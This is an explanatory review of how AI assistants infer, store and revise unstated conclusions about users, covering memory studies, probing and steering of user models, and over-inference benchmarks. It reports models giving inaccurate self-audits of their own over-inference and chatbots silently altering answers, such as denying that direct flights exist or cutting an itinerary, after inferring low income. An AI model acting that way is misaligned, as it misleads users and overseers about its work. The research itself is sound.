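# How AI assistants should state and revise predictive inferences about individual users

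## What counts as an inference about a user?

An *inference about a user* is a conclusion that an AI assistant draws about a person and that the person did not state. A good answer often depends on things the user never mentioned. For example, someone who asks for a cheap dinner recipe for one has said nothing about income or living arrangements, but both affect what to suggest.

These conclusions matter more now that assistants carry notes from one conversation to the next. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) points to two further changes. OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT that depend on what the conversation is about, and people have begun to hand tasks to AI agents, which may pass on what they infer. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) argues that what a company does with prompts in training now matters less for privacy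 than whether the prompts shape the system's picture of the person, and what else the company can do with that picture. People disagree about whether an assistant should tell users what it has concluded about them, how firmly it should state its conclusions, and what should happen when the user objects.

### From messages to conclusions

In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, a woman called Alice is ill and wants an assistant's help with a brief email asking her manager for time off. Her request doesn't mention what her job is, how she gets on with her manager or any details of her health. A language model can still make a plausible guess at all three, because its training text includes a great deal about workplaces and how people write to their superiors. A draft that uses the manager's first name and includes a joke, for example, suggests a closer relationship than a stiff, apologetic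 one does.

Monteiro and colleagues describe the process as two hops. The first extracts explicit facts about the user from the messages, and the second derives conclusions from those facts. In a fuller version of the sick-leave case, the messages yield three facts: the user wants help editing a sick-leave note, she can send a client handoff tonight, and she woke up with a fever again. From these their system derives, among other things, that she may have an ongoing health problem and may feel pressure to work while sick. It gives the conclusion about pressure a confidence score of 78% and a sensitivity score of 84%, where sensitivity is an estimate of how private or potentially harmful the conclusion is. Both scores are a model's estimates about its own output, not measured success rates.

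The second hop needs general knowledge about people in her position, which the user did not supply. Another of their examples shows this more clearly. If someone works as a software engineer at Google, the system may conclude that the person earns $180,000 to $250,000, based on what large technology firms usually pay. This conclusion relies on a *base rate*, which is how common a trait is in the relevant population before anyone knows anything about the individual. The base rate is more informative about Google engineers as a group than about this one, who might earn less because of working part-time or in Warsaw.

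Monteiro and colleagues also make this point in terms of information theory, but their wording seems slightly off. They write that the mutual information between the input and the inferred attribute is low, while outside knowledge makes the attribute recoverable. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an employer's name narrows a salary to a band, the name carries plenty of information about the salary for any reader who knows the pay scales. It is safer to say that the salary does not appear in the text.

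A system *over-infers* when it claims more about a user than the evidence supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests for this with invented personas. Each persona has fifteen attributes but reveals exactly three, usually a job and a hobby or two, so anything a model asserts about the other twelve goes beyond what the persona told it.

### Where stating ends

A *stated fact* is something the user asserted, but the line between stated and inferred can be hard to draw. *Gated Memory* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Manoj, 2026) distinguishes "I have a son" from "gift ideas for my son". Its system labels the first as directly stated because the user asserts that the son exists. The second only mentions him, so the system labels it as inferred and keeps it provisionally until it finds more evidence.

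The first hop, from what a user says to what the system records, can also go wrong by itself. Suppose a user says that she drove an SUV last weekend because the rental firm had nothing else. An ordinary extraction step shortens this to "user drives SUV", which is also what it would record for someone who owns one. The word "rental" was the only evidence that she didn't own the SUV, and no later step can recover it once the system has discarded the sentence.

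Saraswat and colleagues forbid their system to assert anything the conversation does not support. In their example, a user says only "he is seven", and the system should record that the user's child is seven but not invent a son. Even this record goes beyond what the user said, because "he" could be a nephew, a pupil or a dog.

*PreCoMem* (2026), another memory design, gives its model three rough tests for telling an explicit fact from a tentative guess. Did the user say it, or is the model inferring it? Is it concrete or self-reported, or is it an abstract trait, a hidden goal or an underlying cause? Would ten people shown the same message all agree on it? Alice's fever passes all three tests. Her supposed feeling of pressure fails all three, since another reader might see the offer to send the handoff as ordinary courtesy to a client. The son in the gift request fails the first test because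 the user never said he exists, but passes the third because all ten readers would agree that he does. His existence is an inference under the definition above, though one so close to the user's words that hedging it would be silly. It is therefore often useful to ask how far a conclusion goes beyond what the person said.

### What an assistant remembers

*Memory* is what an assistant stores about a user from one conversation and uses in later ones. Monteiro and colleagues reserve the word for the facts that the first hop extracts. Their definition separates facts from inferences, but real stores contain both. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European law and donated it. They had a language model rate how well each entry followed from everything the user had written. It rated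 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the stored memory was "User likes Nirvana."

The ratings at the bottom of that scale are probably too harsh, because some entries drew on uploaded files that the rating model never saw. Still, roughly a fifth of these memories went beyond what the user had said. An entry can therefore be both a memory and an inference, since "memory" describes where a system keeps information and "inference" describes how the system arrived at it.

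A chatbot may also store something the user never asked it to keep. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) divides chatbot memory into saved memories, which the user has explicitly asked the chatbot to keep, and reference memories, which the provider's system infers from past chats. The donated data don't fit this division neatly. Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" or "store" and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the 2,050 entries, about 4%. A keyword search will miss some requests, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to account for the other 96%.

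Memory is only the readable part of what a system may hold about a user. The wider term, *user model*, covers everything the system represents about the user, whether written down or inside the network.

### Traits, present states and future behaviour

The conclusions an assistant might draw about Alice fall into three kinds, and they differ in what would show them to be wrong.

Some inferences concern a user's traits, such as her job, her age, a chronic illness or a conscientious character. The obvious way to check them is to ask her, as Monteiro and colleagues did in a user study where people rated whether each inference was accurate about them or their lives. Her answer settles what her job title is, but it may not settle whether she has an ongoing illness, since she could have a condition that no doctor has yet found. Inferences about character are even harder to check. *PreCoMem* gives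 "User is materialistic" as an example of a guess, and it is hard to think of an observation that everyone would accept as proof either way. A user's agreement shows that she recognises herself in the description, but it doesn't prove that the description is true.

Other inferences concern what Alice wants or feels now. She is the best source for these and nearly the only one, but a week later she may not remember whether she offered to send the handoff because she felt guilty or because it would take five minutes. Asking her can also influence her answer, if she had not thought of herself as under pressure until someone suggested it.

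Dash and colleagues found some content about the user's mental life in 52% of memory entries. Of those entries, 73% recorded desires, 16% intentions and 14% emotions. Dash and colleagues also borrow from personality psychology the idea of a continuum from passing states to stable traits. An entry such as "feels pressure to work while sick" is closer to a passing state, but if an assistant reads it six months later without its date, it will look like a trait.

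The remaining kind of inference, *prediction* in the narrow sense, is about what she will do. For example, she may send the handoff tonight, ask for another week off, or start looking for a different job. The assistant can ask what she plans to do, but it has to wait to find out whether she does it. Developers of "proactive" agents care about these predictions because their agents are meant to anticipate the user's next action so that she doesn't have to ask.

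An assistant's response can make its prediction about a user impossible to check. Suppose the assistant expects Alice to keep working while she is ill, so it urges her to rest, and she does. Nobody can then find out whether she would have kept working without that advice.

The broader term *predictive inference* covers inferences about a hidden trait, an intention or future behaviour that a system holds with some probability. The probability makes them even harder to check. If Alice replies that she feels no pressure at all, she has not refuted a claim made at 78%, because that figure leaves about a one-in-five chance that the claim is false. Testing the figure would require collecting many claims made at 78% and counting how many were true. The match between stated confidence and actual success is called *calibration*, and a user cannot judge it from a single claim about herself.

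### Requested, volunteered and silent inferences

Users sometimes ask for inferences directly. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to reveal my 'Shadow Persona'*, the writer had ChatGPT describe them from past interactions alone and found the result an honest reflection of their habits. Another Tom's Guide article, *I used these 5 prompts to see what ChatGPT knows about me*, includes a prompt that asks for the user's blind spots. Surfshark (2025), which sells privacy software, asked several chatbots to mark which details they had been told and which they had inferred. This is close to asking for *provenance*, the record of which messages an inference came from.

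The two Tom's Guide pieces are weak tests of accuracy because they rely mainly on whether the writer recognizes themselves in the description, and a description vague enough to fit most people would pass. It is also unclear whether an assistant answering such a question is reporting a conclusion it had already drawn or drawing one only because it was asked.

Other requests require an inference about the user. To answer "Is this relationship right for me?", an assistant needs some view of who is asking. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 68,000 prompts from public collections, found that people increasingly treated language models as authorities on such subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. These users want a verdict and may not notice that it depends on a guess about them.

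A *volunteered* inference is one the assistant states without being asked. For example, it might draft Alice's email and then add that she seems to feel obliged to keep working while ill. A *silent* inference shapes the answer but isn't stated in it. If the assistant silently made the same inference about Alice, it might write a more apologetic email, perhaps with a promise to stay reachable by phone, and she would see only the email. *What gives you away*, a forum post, gives another example of a silent inference, in which a model that presumes a user is poor may leave expensive flights out of a list of travel options. The post presents this as a possibility and includes no data on how often it happens.

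Using an inference silently can also reinforce it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a loop, common to conversational AI and social media feeds, in which a service observes behaviour, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents and then observes the response. If Alice is too tired to edit the apologetic draft and sends it unchanged, her acceptance looks like evidence that she wanted it that way. The paper's comparison with social media is conceptual, and it does not claim that the resulting harms are of similar size.

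Some silent inference is acceptable, since nobody can draft an email to a manager without assuming something about how formal it should be. There can also be too many inferences to announce. The system that Monteiro and colleagues built drew 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages, about two per message. It was designed to produce inferences, so an ordinary assistant may draw fewer, but one that announced them all at close to that rate would bury the email Alice asked for.

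### Three choices

An assistant's designers therefore have to decide which inferences it should disclose. *Disclosure* means telling the user what the assistant has inferred. In Alice's case, this might be a remark beside the draft or an entry on a page she can open when she likes.

They also have to decide how to word the inference. The assistant can assert that Alice feels under pressure, or it can *hedge*, which means wording the inference to show how uncertain it is. Monteiro and colleagues' system hedges by writing that she "may feel" pressure. The ChatGPT memory about Nirvana has no hedge, although the request it was based on supports it only weakly. Anyone who reads that entry later, including the assistant, can't tell from it that it began as a guess.

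*Contestation* is a user's challenge to an inference and the process for responding to it. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference before the assistant relies on it. A proposed *right to reasonable inferences* would go further by requiring high-risk inferences to be justified in advance and letting users challenge them afterwards. A designer could also give users no way to challenge inferences.

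The first decision limits the last. If the assistant doesn't mention that it has assumed Alice is under pressure, she can still delete the promise to stay reachable by phone. That fixes the email but doesn't change the assistant's conclusion about her.

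## How does an assistant form a picture of the person it is talking to?

A system can hold a conclusion such as the one about Alice's work pressure in several places. Some of what an assistant represents about her exists only as numbers inside the network while it processes her message, and she can't read those. Some is saved text, which she can read and which the provider feeds back to the network in later conversations. A few systems also keep a list of statements about the user, each with a confidence score, and revise it as new evidence comes in.

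### Reading the network

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and updates them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Teenagers write differently from pensioners, and telling them apart makes the next word easier to predict, so a model trained on writing by both may well learn to separate them, even though nobody programs the stream to include the user's age or gender. The *latent user model* is the part of the user model that exists only as patterns in this internal activity.

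Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user inside a prominent open-source chatbot. They needed conversations labelled with facts about the user, but real ones are scarce, so they had ChatGPT and Llama, Meta's open model, play users of different ages (children, adolescents, adults and older adults), levels of schooling, and socioeconomic status (lower, middle and upper). They also varied gender, but dropped the non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Any tool trained on these data will therefore classify every user as male or female.

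The next step was to train *probes*, simple classifiers that read one property from the network's activity. A linear probe for gender takes the list of numbers h that the network has computed for a conversation and calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the probability that the user is, say, female. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p agrees with the labels as often as possible. A probe this simple can't work out much by itself, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already there in an accessible form.

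Probing succeeded on the role-played users for all four attributes. But a language model playing a woman may write like a stereotype of one, and a probe could learn the stereotype. A follow-up paper, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), therefore tested probes trained on the synthetic conversations on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. Without any further training, the probes were right 89.5% of the time, which suggests they had learned more than role-played stereotypes. Still, the test covered only gender, Reddit comments aren't chats with an assistant, and the figure depends on the mix of people in the sample. If nine in ten of the commenters were men, a probe that always predicted "male" would do about as well.

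### Steering

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains information about the user, but not that the answers depend on it. Chen and colleagues tested for dependence in two steps. They first used the probes to measure how facts about the user in the conversation changed the internal representation. Then they changed the representation directly, kept the user's request the same, and looked at how this affected the answer.

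The direct change uses the probe's own weights. The list w can be read as a direction in the space of possible activity, along which "more female" or "higher status" increases. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the network's activity:

h′ = h + αw

A larger α pushes the estimate further, and a negative α pushes it the other way. The researchers repeated this across 120 user requests. They report that steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the information about the user in the conversation. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items.

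In an example from the 2024 paper, a chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights from Boston to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. An assistant that guesses someone is short of money might reasonably list cheap flights first, but here the guess changed what the chatbot said about which flights exist.

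The 2025 work extended the finding to several open-weight chatbots, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the user model plays a causal role in the chatbots' responses. I would put more weight on the existence of these effects than on their size.

Steering can push a network into states that no ordinary conversation produces, so a change that is large under steering may be small in everyday use. The comparison with information written into the conversation partly addresses this concern, because people do give chatbots that kind of information.

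### The dashboard

Chen and colleagues also built a panel beside the chat window that showed users the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updated the estimates as the conversation went on. A user who disagreed with an estimate, or was merely curious, could change it, and the system would steer the network to match the new value.

Nineteen people tried the system. They used the controls to correct wrong estimates and to test how changing an attribute affected the chatbot's answers. In one test, with the user's status set to low, the chatbot answered a request for a ten-day Maldives itinerary with an eight-day one and did not mention the change. These tests exposed biased behaviour, and participants reported a greater sense of control.

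Nobody could have noticed the missing days from a single answer, because an eight-day itinerary looks normal to someone who hasn't seen the longer one. The dashboard made the comparison easy, but it needs access to the network's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also covers only the four attributes that someone trained probes for, so it wouldn't have shown a user that her answers depended on a guess about her health.

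### Changing one cue at a time

Probes can also show which parts of a message change an estimate. Chen and colleagues removed single words from users' messages and recorded how the probe's prediction changed. In 2026, an independent experimenter extended this work in a study published on a forum, using a small Llama model and probes of the same design. The experimenter wrote 48 neutral messages on topics such as travel, cooking and tech support, then made 520 pairs of versions that differed in only one feature.

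A single emoji changed the gender estimate more than any other edit, flipping it in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. A single edit towards more complex grammar tended to raise the education estimate by around 17%, while typing errors or missing capitals sometimes lowered it. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the status estimate in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget words such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. British or American spelling made almost no difference.

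The gender readings also show how much a starting assumption matters. For a neutral message, the probe gave a 94% probability that the user was male. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to about 50%. Both phrases moved the estimate by the same amount in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which equal steps stand for equally strong evidence. The neutral message sits at 2.75, the dad at 5.5 and the mum at 0. The mum's reading stopped near 50% because it started from a default that works like a base rate of 94% men, not because "mum" counted for less than "dad". Some of that default may come from the probe, whose constant b reflects role-played conversations rather than short neutral questions.

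The experimenter retrained the probes on three other models, from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, and found much the same pattern of sensitivities, with correlations of about 0.9. The sizes of the effects varied more. In two of the three models, an emoji affected the gender estimate less than half as strongly as in the first model.

An assistant's estimate of a user can evidently have a large effect on one answer and little on another. In one demonstration, limited to a single conversation, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji changed the model's estimate of the user's gender from male to female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the estimate back to male, the change in tone disappeared. In another informal test, a model's estimates of two users' incomes differed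 about tenfold, but the salaries it advised them to ask for differed by only about 2%. The differences were larger for more open-ended questions.

### What ChatGPT wrote down

The network's activity doesn't carry over to a new conversation, so a conclusion about the user lasts only if the system saves it. The best public evidence of what one assistant saved is Dash and colleagues' study of 2,050 donated ChatGPT memories.

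The researchers recruited 80 people who had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and at least 90 days of active use. ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named "bio", and these calls appeared in the data that participants donated, so the researchers could match each entry to the message that triggered it. Sixty-five of the 80 participants had entries. Their conversations contained 22,971 prompts, so ChatGPT saved something at roughly one prompt in eleven, nearly always without being asked.

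The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It classified 28% as containing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. This figure is rough, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. It is also probably too low under the GDPR's definition, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A note in someone's account about their taste in music would seem to qualify.

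About 7% of the 2,050 entries, or roughly 144, fell into the law's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinion. Health was the most common category, and 35% of participants had some health information in their memories. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store such information on its own initiative. However, the researchers found only 84 explicit requests of any sort. Even if all of them had concerned sensitive data, about 60 of the sensitive entries would have been stored without an explicit request.

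The 52% of entries with psychological content covered much more than taste in music. One recorded that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. Another noted that the user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. Dash and colleagues think the mix of entries reflects the product's purpose. A broad interest category is enough for an advertiser, but an assistant needs to know what the person is trying to do if it is to resume a conversation next month.

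The study's most reassuring figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in the user's context, depends heavily on which text the memories are compared with. The study measured the share of an entry's words that also appear in the comparison text. That share was 47% for the message that triggered the entry and 63% for all the user's messages in the same conversation. It reached 84% only when the comparison text included the full history, which contained memories that ChatGPT had written earlier. A false memory that ChatGPT later repeated would therefore count as grounded. Common words will also match something in months of chat. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, which is better evidence of faithfulness, although these ratings drew on the same full history.

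Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate how ChatGPT chooses what to save. When they applied these models to all the prompts, including the ten in eleven from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, the share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. By saving selectively, ChatGPT had kept some sensitive material out of its saved memories, though that material remained available in the chats.

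### From saved notes to background synthesis

ChatGPT no longer relies on saved notes alone. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), the first version of memory, launched in April 2024, wrote entries only during a conversation and depended on strong cues such as "remember". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and builds a picture of the user. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, describes the results as "insights" gathered from past chats. OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version in June 2026.

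Dash and colleagues counted "bio" entries, which would not capture a picture assembled in this way. Their study is good evidence about saved memories but provides little evidence about what ChatGPT uses now.

The new design is meant partly to keep track of time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July should later become a note that the user went there. OpenAI tests whether the assistant recalls relevant facts, follows preferences and handles the passage of time. According to the company's results, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 versions, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests measure how well the assistant uses what the user has said, so a system could do very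 well on all three and still draw poor conclusions about things the user never mentioned.

An example from OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate what a user said from what the model inferred. It describes a traveller who enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. In the sample answer, the model steers this person away from Singapore's hawker centres "because you dislike cramped solo seating". A reader can't tell whether the traveller had once complained about such seating or the model inferred the dislike from a preference for quiet dinners.

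### General User Models

The systems above mostly don't record uncertainty. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a design centred on it, the General User Model (GUM). A GUM monitors what a person does on a computer and keeps a list of plain-language statements about them, called propositions. Each proposition has a confidence score, the observations it is based on and a written rationale. Monteiro and colleagues adapted this design for the system that produced the inferences about Alice.

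The process starts with an observation such as a screenshot or an email. One model turns screenshots into text, and an audit step is meant to block material that the user would not expect the system to keep, such as a banking password. A language model then explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes a proposition and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. In the paper's example, a wedding invitation on the screen supports "User is invited to friend's wedding" with full confidence. The guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

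The system next searches its list for related propositions. Recent ones count for more. It multiplies each search score by

γ = exp(−2 × α × age in days)

where α is a decay score that the language model assigns to each proposition. With α at 0.1, a proposition keeps about 82% of its weight after a day, and with α at 1 it keeps about 14%. The idea is that "User is eating ice cream" should fade faster than "User is a Ph.D. student". Oddly, the paper elsewhere gives the student a score of 1.0 and describes that as slow decay, which is the reverse of what the formula does.

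Finally, the system revises. If a new proposition bears on an old one, the language model sees both, with their evidence, and writes a replacement. The paper works through a case:

| | Proposition | Confidence (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 |
| New | User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting | 6 |
| Revised | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 |

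Contradictory evidence can lower a proposition's score. If the score reaches zero, the proposition stays on the list but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

The revised proposition claims more than either of the originals. "Regularly distracted" turns two episodes into a habit and adds a judgement about it, while the confidence rises to the maximum. Two observations can reasonably support a conclusion better than one, but both of these may have other explanations. Someone who looks at recipes while writing may be taking a break, and someone who sends them to a colleague may be answering a question. The paper's first author cheerfully admits to the habit, but the same kind of inference about drinking could do more damage.

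### How well the propositions held up

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people gave it their last 200 messages and judged a sample of the resulting propositions. They marked 76% as accurate, including every proposition with a confidence of 10. Versions without retrieval (73%) and without both retrieval and revision (74%) were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full version's propositions in side-by-side comparisons.

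The full version's main advantage was in its confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and the full version scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without retrieval.

A Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than a constant guess would get. If 76% of propositions are true, a system that assigned 76% to every one would score 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of propositions accurate, but the Brier score worsened to 0.28. Assigning 50% to every proposition would score 0.25. Shaikh and colleagues describe the scores in both studies as calibrated, and point out that the error came from too little confidence, which they consider safer than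 too much. That is a fair point about the consequences, but the scores from the screen study were still worse than no information for judging how likely a given proposition was to be true.

The samples were small, and the five screen-study participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance. Some individual errors are more instructive than the averages. One participant found that the system had inferred something about their interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. Other users' models gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant said the emails in their account weren't representative of their life.

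### What current assistants combine

Commercial assistants now draw on a similarly wide range of sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT may use about them, and some answers come with a list of the sources that contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

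Anthropic's Claude keeps a more itemised record. It used to summarise conversations after they ended, but *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Claude now adds to a set of topics during the chat and shares them with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. Users can open and edit each topic; a later section covers whether their corrections last. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

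Google's Gemini can draw on the most information from outside the chat. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes an optional feature that connects it to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. When Woodward, a Google vice-president, asked about tyres for the family minivan, Gemini suggested an all-weather set because it had found photos of road trips to Oklahoma. He notes that it can also make mistakes, such as assuming from hundreds of photos at a golf course that someone loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays. Google aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health.

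The controls that the three companies describe all apply to text and files. They cover what the assistant saves, what it may search and which apps it can open. When an assistant retrieves a saved note, the network processes it along with the user's new message, and the note can shift the same internal estimates that Chen and colleagues adjusted directly. Deleting the note removes that influence, but the network can still form a new estimate from the words and emoji in the next message.

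## How often are these inferences right?

When a trait is rare, a system can be good at detecting it and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Many of the things people would least like an assistant to get wrong, such as an illness or a personal crisis, are rare.

### Base rates and calibration

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are going through a divorce, and a detector scans everyone's messages to find them. It flags 90% of the users who are divorcing, but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, such as someone asking on a friend's behalf or writing a novel about a custody case. Among 10,000 users, 200 are divorcing, and the detector flags 180 of them along with 490 of the other 9,800. Only about 27% of the 670 users it flags are divorcing.

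The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(trait | flag) = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of people with the trait whom the detector catches, and f is the share of people without it whom the detector wrongly flags. If h and f stay the same, the share of flagged people who have the trait depends only on b. In a group where 40% of people were divorcing, 92% of those flagged by the same detector would be divorcing.

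Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 94.9% of the 10,000 users correctly, but a detector that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.

A calibrated assistant would put the chance that a flagged user is divorcing at 27%. Reporting 90% would be a mistake, because that is the chance that the detector flags a user who is divorcing. A useful inference also has to separate people who have the trait from people who don't. An assistant that gave every user a 2% chance of divorcing would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help identify which users are divorcing.

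More evidence helps if it is independent of the evidence the system already has. The flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 49 by h/f, which is 18. A second, independent clue of the same strength would multiply them by 18 again and raise the probability to about 87%. But two messages about the same novel are one clue, and a system that counts them as two will wrongly become confident that the user is getting divorced.

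### What models add to three facts

Assistants rarely base what they write about a user on a detector with known error rates. *The Personalization Mirage* instead measures how much of what they write is supported by the evidence. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented personas who each reveal three facts. Fifty personas fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, fifty defy them, and fifty do neither.

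Twelve models from seven families received the three facts and an instruction to be specific and personal. They did six tasks for each persona: write a dating profile, plan a weekend away, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday gift, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the personas from the answers and sorted them into four classes.

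| Class | Meaning | Example | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Enjoys climbing, from a message about a climbing trip | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step | Might be a night owl, from a message about watching anime at 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | Has a modern apartment, because she is a software engineer | 10.5% |
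| Fabricated | Has no support | Wants a partner who loves adventure, from a message about climbing and one about a cat | 31.1% |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference. The over-inference rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a mean of 41.6%. It varied more by task: 27.0% for the gift, 28.5% for the dating profile, 38.7% for the weekend, 39.8% for the source of stress, 48.2% for the letter and 57.8% for the home. A model can base a gift on a hobby the user mentioned, but it can't work out the user's furniture from three facts about work and climbing.

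One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge on 95% of them about whether the claim was an over-inference. The overall rate of over-inference therefore looks reliable, at least under the benchmark's own rules. The ranking of the models is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6, which is closely related to the judge, came second best and no other judge checked the result.

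However, the benchmark checks only whether the three facts about a user support a claim, so the claim that the software engineer has a modern apartment counts as a stereotype even if it is true. The benchmark also penalises claims prompted by the task itself. A user who asks for a weekend itinerary is presumably planning a weekend trip, but that claim counts as fabricated because none of the three facts mentions travel. The paper acknowledges that the rates for such tasks are therefore an upper bound. Someone who asks an assistant to imagine their apartment also knows that the answer will be a guess. The results therefore don't show that 42% of what assistants say about users in ordinary conversation is false.

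The models did much better when asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and explain their reasoning for each item. The same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the listed items incorrect. Part of the improvement arose because the lists included facts the user had stated, and because the models weren't asked to describe a home. Still, the contrast suggests that models can often tell what the evidence supports, but go beyond it when a task calls for vivid detail. Asking an assistant to list its evidence before it writes a personalised answer might therefore help, although the paper tested no remedies.

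Models over-inferred more about personas who fit stereotypes (44.8%) than about personas who defied them (37.0%), and this held for all twelve models. The judge classified claims using only the three revealed facts, so the difference probably comes from those facts. A kindergarten teacher who mentions both a hand-knitted scarf and a 500-pound deadlift gives a model more information and makes it harder for the model to rely on the stereotype of a kindergarten teacher.

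### Self-audits and growing profiles

After each answer, the models also sorted their own claims into the four classes. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate of over-inference, 13.0%, but had the highest rate according to the judge. Kimi K2.5 reported the highest, 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have higher judged rates. With only twelve models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the true correlation could be close to zero. Either way, a low self-reported rate is a poor reason to choose one model over another, because it may only reflect lenient self-grading.

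A model's audit is more useful for comparing its own answers with each other. When one answer had an above-median rate of over-inference and another had a below-median rate, the model's audit gave the worse answer the higher rate between 58% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps to decide which answers need checking, but it doesn't identify which claims in them are wrong.

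*The Personalization Mirage* also includes a pilot in which models kept a structured memory of a persona through eight rounds of new messages. GPT-5.5 went from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15. The five models that accumulated entries fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of them per round.

These counts come from only two personas, and some growth was built into the design because the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The differences between models are more informative, and so is GPT-5.5's handling of one contradiction. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept that entry after the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, although the prompt allowed the model to delete it. A later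 section covers failures to update in more detail.

### Inferences from real conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used a Llama model to extract lasting user attributes from real ChatGPT conversations in a public collection and from three synthetic datasets. Three annotators then judged 1,983 of these attributes. The share they rejected or were unsure about was about 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for the synthetic data, so tests on synthetic data probably overstate how well these systems work.

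Overgeneralisation caused 54% of the doubtful cases. For example, the system concluded from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another 16%, it mistook the content of a task for information about the user, as when it concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. It would make the same mistake with the imaginary novelist in the divorce example.

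The annotators were reading strangers' chats, and they agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They could judge whether a conversation supported an attribute, but not whether the attribute was true of the user. The person who wanted the translation, for example, may really have been learning French.

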